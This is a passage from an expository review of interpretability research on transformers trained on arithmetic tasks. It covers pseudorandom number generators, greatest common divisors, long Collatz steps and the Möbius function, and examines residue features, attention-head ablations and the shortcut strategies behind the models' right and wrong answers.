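which reads two numbers instead of three but reaches further back. A model that relies on it can't make the first prediction, because it needs four earlier numbers and only three exist. Accuracy at each position therefore shows which formula the model has learned.

Other rules have shortcuts that only become available later in the sequence. When the shortcut became available after a delay of at most three positions, the models readily learned it and struggled to learn the original rule. With a delay of five or seven, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With a delay of nine or more, they learned the original rule directly. Weighting errors on the first prediction 40 times as heavily suppressed the shortcut. A model can therefore predict almost all of a sequence correctly without using the rule that generated it.

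Chen and colleagues also tested which earlier numbers the predictions depend on. They trained models on sequences that each followed one of two rules, both using the last two numbers, and the model had to infer which rule applied. They then replaced the early part of a sequence with random numbers, keeping only a short correct stretch at the end. Accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, even though the attention maps showed that the model gave some weight to the early numbers, which it didn't need. A similar test on Tao and colleagues' model, with random numbers everywhere except at chosen distances, could show which of the faint lines matter.

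Probes can also miss information that a model uses, and the same two-rule task gives another example. Linear probes on one-layer models couldn't tell which rule a sequence followed, even though these models applied both rules correctly and so must use information about the rule somewhere. In two-layer models, the probes succeeded in the second layer.

### A modulus the model has not seen

If the modulus also changes between sequences, the model can't build one set of remainders into its embeddings. The remainder modulo 7 is useful when the modulus is 2352 (2⁴ × 3 × 7²) but not when it is 2048. Tao and colleagues trained a four-layer model on sequences with 128 different moduli up to 2457 and tested it on 1800, 2048 and 2352, which they had kept out of the training data.

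The embeddings of this model form a half circle along the first principal component. The second component separates even from odd numbers, and the third groups numbers by their remainder modulo 3. In a model trained on modular addition, the numbers can form a closed circle because the modulus counts as zero. Here the modulus varies, so the circle would close at a different number for each sequence.

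The attention heads in the first layer sort the numbers further. Tao and colleagues applied PCA to the output of each head and found one that groups numbers modulo 14, another modulo 4 and a third modulo 3. Two more heads process remainders modulo 5. The first outputs they analyzed came from the start of the sequence, where a head can attend only to the first number, so the groups must come from the values the head computes and not from which position it attends to. The groups stayed the same at later positions and for other sequences.

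To test whether the model uses these heads, the researchers removed them one at a time by replacing each entry of a head's output with a single average value. They then measured the model's accuracy on each digit in the residue number system. For 2352, there are four digits in base 2, one in base 3 and two in base 7.

| Modulus | Head removed | Effect on the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7² | Modulo 14 | Base-7 digits lost; the others worse but above chance |
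| 2352 | Modulo 3 | Worse, most of all in the base-3 digit |
| 1800 = 2³ × 3² × 5² | Modulo 3 | Base-3 digits much worse; the others mostly intact |
| 2048 = 2¹¹ | Modulo 4 | All digits lost |
| 2048 | Modulo 14 | Much worse, but some accuracy remains |
| 2048 | Modulo 3 | Little change; a few bits slightly better early on |

The selective damage is the best evidence. If removing a head only caused general disruption, it wouldn't affect specifically the base-7 digits in one case and the base-3 digits in another. The results for 2048 also fit, because a head that groups numbers modulo 14 also encodes their parity, which matters for a power of two, while a head that groups them modulo 3 provides no useful information.

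The model needs a rough estimate of the modulus before any of this can help. Another first-layer head attends to the largest numbers so far in the sequence. The largest is a reasonable guess at the modulus, because a full-period sequence eventually includes the number one below it. For a sequence with modulus 2048, the head's output was closest to the embedding of 2033, with neighbouring numbers almost as close.

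Tao and colleagues tested this head by patching. They ran the model on a second sequence with the same seed, *a* and *c* but with modulus 1024, and copied the head's output from that run into the run with modulus 2048. The model then often predicted numbers below 1024. Patching other heads sometimes spoiled the predictions but never had this effect.

So later layers use this head to limit how large the answer can be. It is less clear whether they also use it to select which remainders to work with. A modulus of 1024 is a poor test of this, because both moduli are powers of two and need the same binary digits. The two sequences are identical except for the highest bit, so if the patch had fully changed the model's estimate of the modulus, the model should have predicted the correct next number with that bit removed. The paper reports only that the predictions were often small. Patching in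 a modulus of 1800 and checking for its exact next number would be a stricter test.

An estimate of 2033 is also a problem because 2033 = 19 × 107, and remainders modulo 19 and 107 don't help with modulus 2048. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the low bits to correct the estimate. Its accuracy falls sharply after the lowest five bits, as if it copies those and computes the rest differently. If the lowest five bits repeat as expected, the modulus is probably a multiple of 32. Dividing 2033 by 32 gives about 63.5, which rounds to 64, and 64 × 32 = 2048.

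They call this argument hypothetical, and no experiment has tested it yet. Their more general version rounds both quotients down, which gives 63 for 2033 and 64 for 2048, so it doesn't cover this case. Rounding up would be more natural, because the largest number seen is always below the modulus.

There is some evidence that the model adjusts its look-back distance to the modulus. One second-layer head attended most to positions spaced at multiples of 4 for a sequence with modulus 2048, and at multiples of 14 for a sequence with modulus 2352. Each spacing divides its modulus and preserves the matching remainders. Tao and colleagues believe the model then predicts the higher digits much as the fixed-modulus model does, but they write that the detailed mechanism "remains unclear".

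### Depth and scale

Tao and colleagues found that models needed at least three layers to handle unseen moduli, and this held at several model widths and for test moduli of 1024, 4096 and 16,384. They tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each model size, so a single bad setting can't explain why shallower models failed. They say it is generally unclear whether such thresholds arise because a shallow model can't represent the solution or because training can't find it. The threshold therefore doesn't establish that a model needs three layers to estimate the modulus, choose remainders and combine them.

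We can't infer much about what training will find from a proof that suitable weights exist. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, construct a transformer with one layer and one head that runs a linear congruential generator. It multiplies the previous number by *a* in its attention layer, adds *c*, and reduces the result modulo *m* in its feed-forward block. This is the textbook rule, which needs only the last number. But *a* and *c* are constants in the construction, so it can't predict sequences with different values. Tao and colleagues' trained fixed-modulus model also has one layer and one head, but it predicts by looking back over long distances.

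Whether a model can predict sequences with new moduli also depends on the periods of its training sequences. The models first learned sequences that repeat within the length of their input, which they could continue by copying. They learned the longer ones much later, and began to predict sequences with unseen moduli at the same time. Models trained only on long periods generalised without this delay, while those trained only on short periods never did.

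For larger moduli, Tao and colleagues split each number into digits in base 256. Two-layer models, each trained on a single modulus, could then predict sequences with moduli up to 2³². The number of earlier terms a model needed for perfect predictions grew only as about m^(1/4), where m is the modulus, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many terms. At the top of the range, only one of five models reached perfect accuracy and kept it. Sequences with multipliers chosen for their statistical quality were harder to predict than sequences with arbitrary ones.

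These models can't have used the two-number formula above either. With modulus 2³², the formula needs a number 65,536 places back, but their input contained at most 512 numbers. They must combine more of the earlier numbers or estimate something about *a* and *c*.

A six-layer model trained on 32,768 moduli could predict sequences with unseen moduli up to about 2¹⁶. Among these moduli, models using base 256 = 2⁸ did better on powers of two, and those using base 243 = 3⁵ did better on powers of three. This fits the earlier point that the last digit gives the useful remainders directly, whereas models with one token per number had to learn them from the sequences. Tao and colleagues analyzed embeddings and heads only in the one-token models, so their account may not carry over to the larger models.

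### When the generator scrambles its bits

Programmers know that the low bits have short periods, and newer generators hide this. A permuted congruential generator, for example, updates a hidden number, the state, by the usual linear congruential rule and outputs a scrambled version of part of it. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical computing, uses one by default.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on several such generators. One has a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output, which it computes in three steps. Take the state 10110010 01101101:

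1. Compare the upper and lower halves bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. This gives 11011111.
2. Read the top three bits of the state, 101, as the number 5.
3. Rotate the result from step 1 to the right by 5 places, moving bits that fall off the end to the front. The output is 11111110, or 254.

Because the top bits of the state control the rotation, every output bit has the full period of 65,536 steps. The last bit of the output no longer repeats every two steps, and its position in the state changes from one output to the next.

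Transformers learned to predict these sequences too, but with more difficulty. For 90% accuracy, the models needed to see about ½√m earlier numbers, which is 128 for the 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state. Models trained from random weights on 20-bit states alone got stuck within the available training time. Training worked when it started from a model trained on a smaller generator or mixed in some of that generator's data. Accuracy still jumped at powers of two, so some periodic structure remains after the scrambling, but Tao and Barkeshli did not study what it is.

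PCA of the embeddings gave a very different picture from the earlier one. The first principal component tracks how many of a number's eight bits are zero, and the second tracks how many separate runs of zeros it has, counting the two ends of the number as joined. The top two components divide the 256 numbers into 18 clusters. Numbers whose bits are rotations of each other always fall into the same cluster. For instance, 15, 30, 60 and 120 are 00001111, 00011110, 00111100 and 01111000, and each has one run of four zeros. Modulo 4, 15 leaves a remainder of 3, 30 leaves 2, and 60 and 120 leave 0, so colouring the points by remainder would show no pattern in the clusters.

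In both tasks, the embeddings mainly group numbers by a property that the generator preserves. In a linear congruential sequence, this property is the remainder modulo 2ᵏ, which is the same for terms 2ᵏ steps apart. For rotation, it is the number and arrangement of zeros around the circle of bits. On this view, grouping by residue class is one case of a more general tendency to represent what the generator preserves, and models develop it when remainders help with the task.

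The next two components fit this idea, although rotation does change them. The third compares the bits in even positions with those in odd positions, so rotating a number by one place reverses the component's sign. In the fourth, the weights on the bits repeat with opposite signs every two places. The two components are waves with periods of 2 and 4, respectively, along the bit positions rather than the integers. As with multiplication, a Fourier transform in numerical order would not be designed to find them.

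In models trained on several generators at once, the embeddings again separated numbers by parity, with one broad band for even numbers and one for odd. Tao and Barkeshli describe this grouping as more general but don't explain it. One possible reason is that the mixture includes generators that don't rotate their output. One of them outputs the top half of the state, and its last output bit still repeats sooner than the others, so that bit's position matters again.

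This evidence mostly concerns which features are present. The first four components account for only about 15% of the variance in the embeddings, and the fifth and sixth have no clear interpretation. The same clusters appear at larger moduli, and models that start from a smaller generator's weights learn faster, which suggests that the clusters are useful. But that experiment also transfers all the other weights, which may explain the faster learning. Tao and Barkeshli disabled single heads in the models trained on several generators. In the last layer, two heads mattered for the generator without scrambling but hardly for the one with rotation, and the reverse was true of two others. They did not remove the directions that count zeros or runs, and they leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

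## What do models learn about greatest common divisors and Collatz steps?

The studies described so far looked inside a model. Charton's work on greatest common divisors and his later work with Narayanan on Collatz steps examined only the models' answers. In both cases, the wrong answers followed rules that number theory helped explain.

### A list of divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton trained transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. His base-10 model answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly. Yet of the GCDs from 1 to 100, it could produce only 13 reliably:

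1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

These are all products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. The model almost always outputs the largest number on this list that divides both inputs.

For example, the GCD of 300,020 and 300,040 is 20. The rule correctly predicts 20, because that is the largest number on the list that divides both. The GCD of 300,015 and 300,030 is 15, but the list has no multiples of 3. The largest number on it that divides both is 5, so the rule wrongly predicts 5. Charton tested the model on about 1,000 pairs for each GCD up to 100. The model answered 20 for almost every pair with GCD 20, and 5 for almost every pair with GCD 15.

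The GCDs on the list are there because a number's last few digits are enough to test for them. In base 10, the last digit is enough to test for 2, 5 and 10. Testing for 4, 20, 25, 50 or 100 takes two digits, testing for 8 or 40 takes three, and testing for 16 or 80 takes four. In base 11, where the last digit shows only whether a number is divisible by 11, the model learned just two GCDs. The best result was 38 GCDs, in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

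A model can be right 84.7% of the time with such a short list because most pairs have a small GCD. Two random numbers have GCD *k* with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for *k* = 1 and 15% for *k* = 2. Adding this up over all products of 2s and 5s gives

(6/π²) × 1/(1 − 1/4) × 1/(1 − 1/25) = 84.4%.

The same calculation for base 15 gives 71.2%, and the base-15 model reached 71.7%. Charton's appendix combines the primes with a different formula, which predicts 88.6% and 80.3% for the two bases. His rule therefore fits his results better than his table suggests.

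### How the training data change the list

The rule sorts pairs into classes by the divisors that the model can detect and assigns one answer to each class. In base 10, for example, one class contains the pairs that share a factor of 5 but not 2 or 25. Their GCDs are 5, 15, 35, 45 and so on. Smaller GCDs are more common, and 5 is the right answer for 84% of these pairs, so a model that can't tell them apart does best by always answering 5. It doesn't need to compare the numbers on a list and pick the largest, because the most common answer in each class gives the same result.

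Charton's experiments with other training data support this explanation. When he made every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training, the base-10 model still sorted pairs into classes, but no GCD within a class was more common than the others. After epoch 266 (an epoch was 300,000 examples), the model answered 1 for every pair with no common factor of 2 or 5. One epoch later, it answered 19 for about half of these pairs and 11 for most of the others. After the next epoch it answered 73, and then 7. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, although the number of GCDs it got right hardly changed.

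Less drastic changes to the data made the list longer without breaking the rule. These are the results for base 10:

| Training pairs | Correct GCDs up to 100 | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers up to a million equally likely | 13 | 84.7% |
| As many one-digit as six-digit numbers | 48 | 97.6% |
| The same, with GCD *k* as common as 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*² | 65 | 94.3% |

With more small numbers in training, the model learned all the primes up to 11. Charton compares this to children memorising multiplication tables before attempting harder problems. The last row has the longest list but lower accuracy than the row above it, probably because the model saw fewer pairs with small GCDs, which make up most of the test. In base 2, the same change reduced accuracy to 16.5%, because the model failed to learn the GCD 1.

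The list grows in jumps. A base-1000 model trained on uniformly drawn numbers could predict the same 13 GCDs after 84 epochs, then seemed to stop learning for about 100 more. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220 it had also learned multiples of 3, which brought the list to 22. Charton compares these late jumps to grokking, except that his models always trained on fresh examples, so they had no fixed training set to memorise first.

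Each time a model learns a new prime, it splits its classes of number pairs into those that share that prime as a factor and those that don't. Charton concludes that transformers learn a "sieve algorithm". This describes training well, but the splitting happens over hundreds of epochs, not while the model answers a question. The trained model could answer by testing each divisor in turn, testing them all at once, or recognising particular digit endings. All three methods would produce the same answers, and Charton did not examine the weights to see which, if any, the model uses.

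Charton also trained two kinds of recurrent network, which learned about as many GCDs as the transformers (in base 10, 15 compared with 13). The rule therefore seems to depend mainly on the digits and the training data, and less on the transformer architecture. Charton is right that the rule fully characterises the predictions for most of his training distributions, but it doesn't explain how the model produces them.

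### The long Collatz step

The divisor task had at most a hundred or so common answers. Charton and Narayanan wanted a task with far more, and theirs has 23.5 million different answers for the first 50 million odd numbers.

In their version of the Collatz sequence, an odd number *n* becomes (3n + 1)/2 in one step, since 3n + 1 is always even. An even number becomes *n*/2. Starting from an odd number, a long Collatz step consists of two loops:

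1. Replace *n* by (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. The number of repetitions is *k*.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. The number of halvings is *k'*.

For *n* = 27, the first loop gives 41 and then 62, so *k* = 2. Halving 62 once gives 31, which is odd, so *k'* = 1 and the long Collatz successor of 27 is 31.

There is also a formula for the successor. Each repetition of the first loop multiplies *n* + 1 by 3/2, because (3n + 1)/2 + 1 = 3(n + 1)/2. Repeating this *k* times and then halving *k'* times gives

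successor = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1)/2^k'.

For 27, this is (9/4 × 28 − 1)/2 = 62/2 = 31. The first loop ends when *n* + 1 has no factors of 2 left. Since 28 = 2 × 2 × 7, it ends after two repetitions. In binary, *k* is the number of 1s at the end of *n*, so *k* is 2 for 27, which is 11011.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. The inputs were odd numbers up to 10¹². Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Even bases have an advantage because the last digit shows whether a number is odd or even.

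During training, the models' accuracy plateaued at the same levels. Odd-base models jumped from 25% to about 37%, then 55%, 71% and sometimes 81%. Most even-base models continued to 88%, 92% or higher. Models at the same level also succeeded on nearly the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 models both reached about 82%, and on 98% of 100,000 test numbers, they were both right or both wrong.

### One class at a time

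Charton and Narayanan grouped inputs by their remainders modulo powers of 2 to find out which ones a model gets right. The base-11 model was right for 99.9% of the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 9 modulo 16, and for 96.6% of those that leave 11. For each of the other five odd remainders, it was right less than 1% of the time. Three of the eight odd remainders make up 37.5% of the inputs, which is almost exactly the model's accuracy.

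All the models learned these classes in the same order, though several classes often arrived together.

| Class | Binary ending | *k* and *k'* | Share of odd numbers | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 modulo 8 | 001 | 1 and 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 11 modulo 16 | 1011 | 2 and 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 13 modulo 16 | 1101 | 1 and 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 7 modulo 32 | 00111 | 3 and 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 5 modulo 32 | 00101 | 1 and 3 | 6.25% | 62.5% |
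| 19 modulo 32 | 10011 | 2 and 2 | 6.25% | 68.75% |
| 47 modulo 64 | 101111 | 4 and 1 | 3.125% | 71.875% |

Every number in a class has the same *k* and *k'*. To see why, compare 11 with 27, which is 16 larger:

11 → 17 → 26 → 13
27 → 41 → 62 → 31

The numbers in the second row are larger by 16, 24, 36 and 18. These differences are all even, so the two numbers at each point are either both odd or both even. This means the two sequences take the same steps and stop at the same time. The same is true of 43, 59 and every other number that leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 16.

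In general, each step removes one factor of 2 from the difference. After *k* + *k'* steps, both sequences must end on an odd number, so their difference must still be even and must have started with *k* + *k'* + 1 factors of 2. The last *k* + *k'* + 1 binary digits of *n* therefore determine both loop lengths. Each pair (*k*, *k'*) has exactly one such ending, and its last digit is always 1 because *n* is odd. The other *k* + *k'* digits must all match, so the class contains 1/2^(k+k') of all odd numbers. The classes for (1, 1) and (2, 1) contain 1/4 and 1/8 of them, which add up to the 37.5% level.

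Within a class, the long step reduces to one simple formula. For example, the formula is (3n + 1)/4 for numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 8, and (9n + 5)/8 for numbers that leave remainder 11 when divided by 16.

The second loop length, *k'*, is harder to see in the binary digits than the first, *k*. When *k* = 1, *k'* is one less than the number of digits at the end of the number that match the alternating pattern …010101. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary and its last three digits match, so *k'* = 2, as in the sequence 13 → 20 → 10 → 5. Charton and Narayanan proved a version of this for every *k*, with longer repeating patterns. In a talk in *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton presents the theorem as an example of mathematics found by watching a model learn, and mentions a related theorem from 2006.

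In their discussion, they say that the models learn to use one more binary digit at a time. This is more accurate than their statement that models learn the classes in order of increasing *k* + *k'*, because the models learn the class for (4, 1), where the sum is 5, together with those for (1, 3) and (2, 2), where it is 4.

A model that used only the fact that *n* is odd would be right 25% of the time if it always predicted the most common loop lengths, (1, 1). If it used the last two binary digits, it could predict (1, 1) for numbers ending in 01 and (2, 1), the most common pair, for those ending in 11, which would raise accuracy to 37.5%. Accuracy rises to 56.25% with three digits, 71.9% with four and 82.8% with five, close to the levels in the experiments. As in the divisor models, the inputs fall into classes, and the model predicts the most common answer for each class.

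This also suggests why the training data matter so much here. Charton and Narayanan trained other models on numbers in which every *k* from 1 to 16 was equally common. The loop lengths that had been most common no longer stood out, and nearly all the odd-base models scored close to 0%. Even-base models still learned. Many did worse than before, but those in bases 24 and 48 improved to 100%.

### Predicting the wrong answers

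For 13, *k* = 1 and *k'* = 2. A model that has learned only the case *k'* = 1 uses the formula (3n + 1)/4 and outputs 10 instead of 5. Its answer is twice the correct one because it has in effect halved one time too few.

Charton and Narayanan discovered this kind of error because some models gave many even answers, although successors are always odd. In base 27, 25% of the model's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. If the model had guessed at random between even and odd, only half of its errors would have been even. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2.

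We can check the explanation by predicting how common these errors are. The base-3 model has learned only (1, 1), which covers a quarter of the inputs. Another quarter have *k* = 1 and a larger *k'*, so the model's answers to them should be off by a power of 2. Such errors should make up a third of its total, and the actual figure was 33.1%. The base-11 model has learned (1, 1) and (2, 1). By the same reasoning, 60% of its wrong answers should be off by a power of 2, and 59.3% were.

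When *k* is larger than any the model has learned, the model usually uses the largest one it has learned, with *k'* = 1. For example, a model that has learned only (1, 1) would apply (3n + 1)/4 to 27 and get 20.5, about two thirds of the right answer. The formula always gives a number ending in .5 here, so the model can only output a nearby whole number. That may be why about half of these answers are even.

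Even-base models make the same mistakes, but these are harder to recognize because the models almost always end their answers in an odd digit, as in the training data, even when they get the loop lengths wrong. An error that would otherwise exactly double the correct answer therefore gives a slightly different number. In base 26, the ratio of the predicted answer to the correct one was an exact power of 2 in only 328 of the 10,675 errors, but it was within 0.1% of one in about 6,000. Roughly 2,500 others followed the same pattern with the last digit or two missing.

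Wrong loop lengths account for "over 90%" of errors according to the study's abstract, and 97% on average according to its discussion. The results for individual bases support figures in this range. In base 19, 70% of the errors were off by an exact power of 2, and 90% of the rest matched the rule for large *k*, for a total of 97%. In base 26, the two kinds add up to about 92%.

The explanation doesn't fit the best models, however. In base 24, only 243 of 100,000 answers were wrong, and 93% of those were within 3% of the right answer. An error of one in *k* would change the answer by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of one in *k'* by a factor of 2. These models therefore seem to have had the right loop lengths and made a mistake in the arithmetic. In one ten-digit answer, only the sixth and seventh base-24 digits were wrong. Most of these errors involved a large *k*, which requires multiplying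 by a high power of 3/2. Charton and Narayanan's conclusion that the difficulty lies in the loops and not the arithmetic holds only for the weaker models.

### Does this explain the algorithm?

Charton and Narayanan's rules predict most of the models' answers, right and wrong. But their experiments leave a lot unexplained about how the models produce those answers, even though they write that their observations give "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models".

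None of the models learned the general procedure, which checks after every step whether the number is odd or even and works for any *k*. The base-24 model was right for only 43% of the numbers with *k* = 10 and none of those with *k* = 11 or more. Charton and Narayanan acknowledge this, and Charton says in his talk that the model learns a series of special cases.

A model could still follow an algorithm for a limited range of inputs. It might compute the loop lengths *k* and *k'* and put them into the general formula. Or it might detect that a number leaves remainder 11 when divided by 16 and compute (9n + 5)/8, without representing *k* or *k'*. Both procedures give the same answers. Charton and Narayanan point out that once a model can identify a new class, it gets nearly all of that class right at once, as if it already had the general formula. This is some evidence that the classes share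 arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the model represents *k* and *k'*.

They also trained models to output *k* and *k'* directly, which seems easier because it needs no arithmetic on *n*. Models in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 reached 100%, since they could read the answer from the last few digits. But all the odd-base models stayed at 25% because they always answered (1, 1). Bases 30 and 46 reached only 56%, although models in the same bases had predicted successors much better.

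This is puzzling because an odd-base model that predicts 82% of successors must distinguish inputs with different loop lengths. Charton and Narayanan suggest that models trained on the direct task get stuck at a poor solution. Always answering (1, 1) gets at least one of the two lengths right for 75% of the inputs, so small changes to the model bring little improvement. If they are right, the failure is a result of training and isn't evidence about what the successor models represent. One could test whether a successor model represents the loop lengths by freezing its encoder and training a new decoder to output *k* and *k'*. Gomezjurado Gonzalez reused frozen encoders in a similar way for single Collatz steps in base 8.

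Another possibility was that the models first convert their input to binary. Charton and Narayanan tested this by training models to convert numbers from one base to another. Only 8 of the 108 models they report exceeded 98% accuracy. Six of these converted base 4 to bases 2, 8 and 32, and the other two converted base 12 to base 24. Models converting bases 4 and 36 to base 24 reached 47% at best, and all the others stayed below 0.2%.

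They think this refutes the idea, and it does make a full conversion unlikely. But a number near 10¹² has about 40 binary digits, and a model needs only the last two to reach 37.5% on the Collatz task. It might find those two without finding all 40. Darade and Thorat's models could extract single digits in a new base, although only for numbers below 1,000.

Charton and Narayanan write that it "remains a mystery" how odd-base models find remainders modulo powers of 2, because transformers struggle with the weighted digit sums described earlier. One possible clue is that their models did better in odd bases that leave a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8. The 14 bases of this kind averaged 73%, compared with 58% for the other 14 odd bases. In a second set of runs, the averages were 66% and 56%. The weights are powers of the base, so in these bases they are either all 1 or alternate between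 1 and −1 modulo 8, and the model only has to add and subtract digits to find the remainder modulo 8. The best odd base was 33, where adding the digits gives the right remainder modulo 32.

The divisor study contains a similar hint. When pairs with GCD *k* appeared in training in proportion to 1/*k*, Charton's base-30 model learned the primes 29 and 31 but not 7 or 11. The powers of 30 are all 1 modulo 29, and they alternate between 1 and −1 modulo 31. This pattern would make sense if the models compute some kind of digit sum, but it has exceptions. For example, base 45 did as well on the Collatz task as bases 15 and 17, although 45 is 5 modulo 8, while 15 is −1 and 17 is 1.

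Neither study examined internal vectors, and Charton and Narayanan deliberately treated their models as black boxes. Their results are in one way stronger than a successful probe, because they show that the answers depend on the input's residue class. But they don't show where the model represents the class, or whether it uses a separate feature for each binary digit. In his talk, Charton asks whether researchers could probe these representations. The odd-base models would be the best place to start, because their answers can't be read directly from the last few digits of the input.

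## What do residue features mean when no fast method for the task is known?

Every task so far has a correct and reasonably fast procedure, whether or not the models learned it. For some functions in number theory, nobody knows one. Small transformers trained on these functions still do better than guessing. In the best understood case, most of their success comes from detecting whether a number is even.

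### The Möbius function

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function μ(*n*) is 0 if *n* is not squarefree. Otherwise, it is 1 when *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. So μ(12) = 0, μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. Its square, μ²(*n*), is 1 for squarefree numbers and 0 for all others.

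The obvious way to find either value is to factor *n*, and no known method is much faster. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, trained four-layer transformers with about ten million parameters on both functions, using random integers up to 10¹³.

A network can be right about 97% of the time by checking only whether 4, 9 or 25 divides *n* and otherwise answering "squarefree". To avoid this shortcut, Lowry-Duda replaced the digits of *n* with its remainders modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The first 13 remainders are enough to determine *n*, by the Chinese remainder theorem, but whether 4 divides *n* can't be read directly from any of the 100.

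| Function | Most common value | Accuracy of always giving that value | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ² | 1 | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| μ | 0 | 39.2% | 51.0% |

The models reached these levels after only 200,000 examples, and longer training didn't help. They couldn't distinguish μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1. When Lowry-Duda trained them only on squarefree numbers, where μ(n) is always 1 or −1 and the two values are about equally common, accuracy was close to 50%.

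Several other experiments count against one possible explanation, that the models partly reconstruct *n* from its remainders. Models given the same 100 remainders couldn't predict whether *n* was in the lower or upper half of the range, and they predicted *n* mod 4 poorly. When *n* mod 3 was missing from the input, they couldn't predict it from the other 99 remainders. A model given only *n* mod 2 and *n* mod 3 predicted μ² with 70.1% accuracy, almost as well as the model given all 100.

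### Why parity shifts the odds

A number is squarefree if it is not divisible by p² for any prime *p*. For each prime, a random number passes this test with probability 1 − 1/p². Multiplying these probabilities over all primes gives the probability that a random number is squarefree, which is 6/π², or 60.8%.

If we know that *p* divides *n*, the probability of passing the test for *p* drops to 1 − 1/p, because one in every *p* multiples of *p* is also a multiple of p². If we know that *p* does not divide *n*, it is certain to pass. For *p* = 2, we therefore replace the factor 3/4 in the product by 1/2 for even numbers and by 1 for odd ones:

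P(squarefree, given even) = 0.608 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 40.5%,
P(squarefree, given odd) = 0.608 × 1/(3/4) = 81.1%.

The best guess from parity alone is "not squarefree" for even numbers and "squarefree" for odd ones. This requires no factoring and is right 59.5% of the time for even numbers, 81.1% for odd ones, and 70.3% overall.

Divisibility by 3 shifts the odds as well:

| Which of 2 and 3 divide *n* | Share of all integers | Chance that *n* is squarefree |
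|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/6 | 30.4% |
| Only 2 | 1/3 | 45.6% |
| Only 3 | 1/6 | 60.8% |
| Neither | 1/3 | 91.2% |

Once we know whether *n* is even, divisibility by 3 never moves the chance that *n* is squarefree across 50%, so the best guess stays the same. Larger primes change the guess only in rare combinations, such as odd multiples of 3 × 5 × 7, of which 44% are squarefree. Lowry-Duda calculates that knowing which of the first 25 primes divide *n* allows 70.34% accuracy. The model's 70.64% is slightly higher, but the published counts cover 20,000 test numbers, and chance alone causes differences of about 0.3 percentage points in a sample of that size. The model therefore does about as well as divisibility by small primes allows.

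For μ, divisibility by 3 does help. The best strategy based only on the parity of *n* is to answer 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, which is right half the time. But for odd multiples of 3, μ(n) is 0 with probability 39%, and 1 or −1 with probability 30% each. Answering 0 for these numbers too raises accuracy to 51.5%, close to the model's 51.0%.

The same reasoning explains a result Lowry-Duda found surprising. Models given remainders modulo the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1223, predicted μ² no better than chance, although any five of those remainders determine *n*. If 547 divides *n*, the chance that *n* is squarefree falls only from 60.8% to 60.7%, so the best guess never changes.

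These models use a statistical shortcut. They rely on a feature that tends to accompany the answer, such as evenness, and give whichever answer is more common for numbers with that feature. Computing μ²(n) would instead require finding a square factor of n or ruling one out. More training cannot raise the shortcut's accuracy above the limit set by the features it uses, which is about 70% here. Charton's models for greatest common divisors similarly gave the most common answer within each class. Lowry-Duda notes that the models learn to predict μ rather than compute it, and that discussions with other mathematicians about how to compute it were therefore misleading.

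The shortcut differs somewhat from the parity rule, which would identify 76% of the numbers with a square factor and 67% of the squarefree ones. The model identified 59% and 78%, so it must have called many even numbers squarefree. These may be even numbers with no other small prime factor. Almost exactly half of those are squarefree, so either answer is about equally likely to be right. Lowry-Duda did not examine the models' internal vectors, which might show how the models weigh different primes.

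### Limits on learning the sign

The failure to learn the sign of μ may have a deeper cause. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves that a large class of networks can't learn μ from remainders. The networks have no attention but may have any depth and width. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The input consists of the remainders modulo *d* different primes. Each remainder *r* modulo *p* enters the network as the point at angle 2π*r*/*p* on a circle.
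- The initial weights are random and follow a normal distribution.
- Training uses gradient descent with random noise added at every step. The number of steps, the largest allowed gradient and the inverse of the noise level grow no faster than some power of *d*.
- The numbers are spread evenly over the whole range that the remainders can represent, and *d* is large enough.

Under these assumptions, the network's squared error is almost never noticeably lower than that of always answering 0. For any fixed *c*, the probability that it is lower by at least d⁻ᶜ shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. Pozdnyakov proves a similar result for networks that read the digits of *n* in a prime base.

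The proof uses a symmetry. Adding the same number *s* to every *n* rotates each circle by a fixed angle. The random initial weights have no preferred direction, so training works equally well on the rotated inputs. A network that could learn μ(n) could therefore also learn μ(n + s) for every *s*, where n + s wraps around to the start if it passes the end of the range.

The gradient at each step depends on how strongly the target correlates with functions derived from the current network. Averaged over all the shifts *s*, the square of any such correlation is at most the square of μ's correlation with its best-matching wave in *n*. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that μ's correlation with every wave shrinks faster than any power of 1/log *X*, where *X* is the size of the range. As *X* grows, the signal in the gradient eventually becomes too small to detect above the noise added during training.

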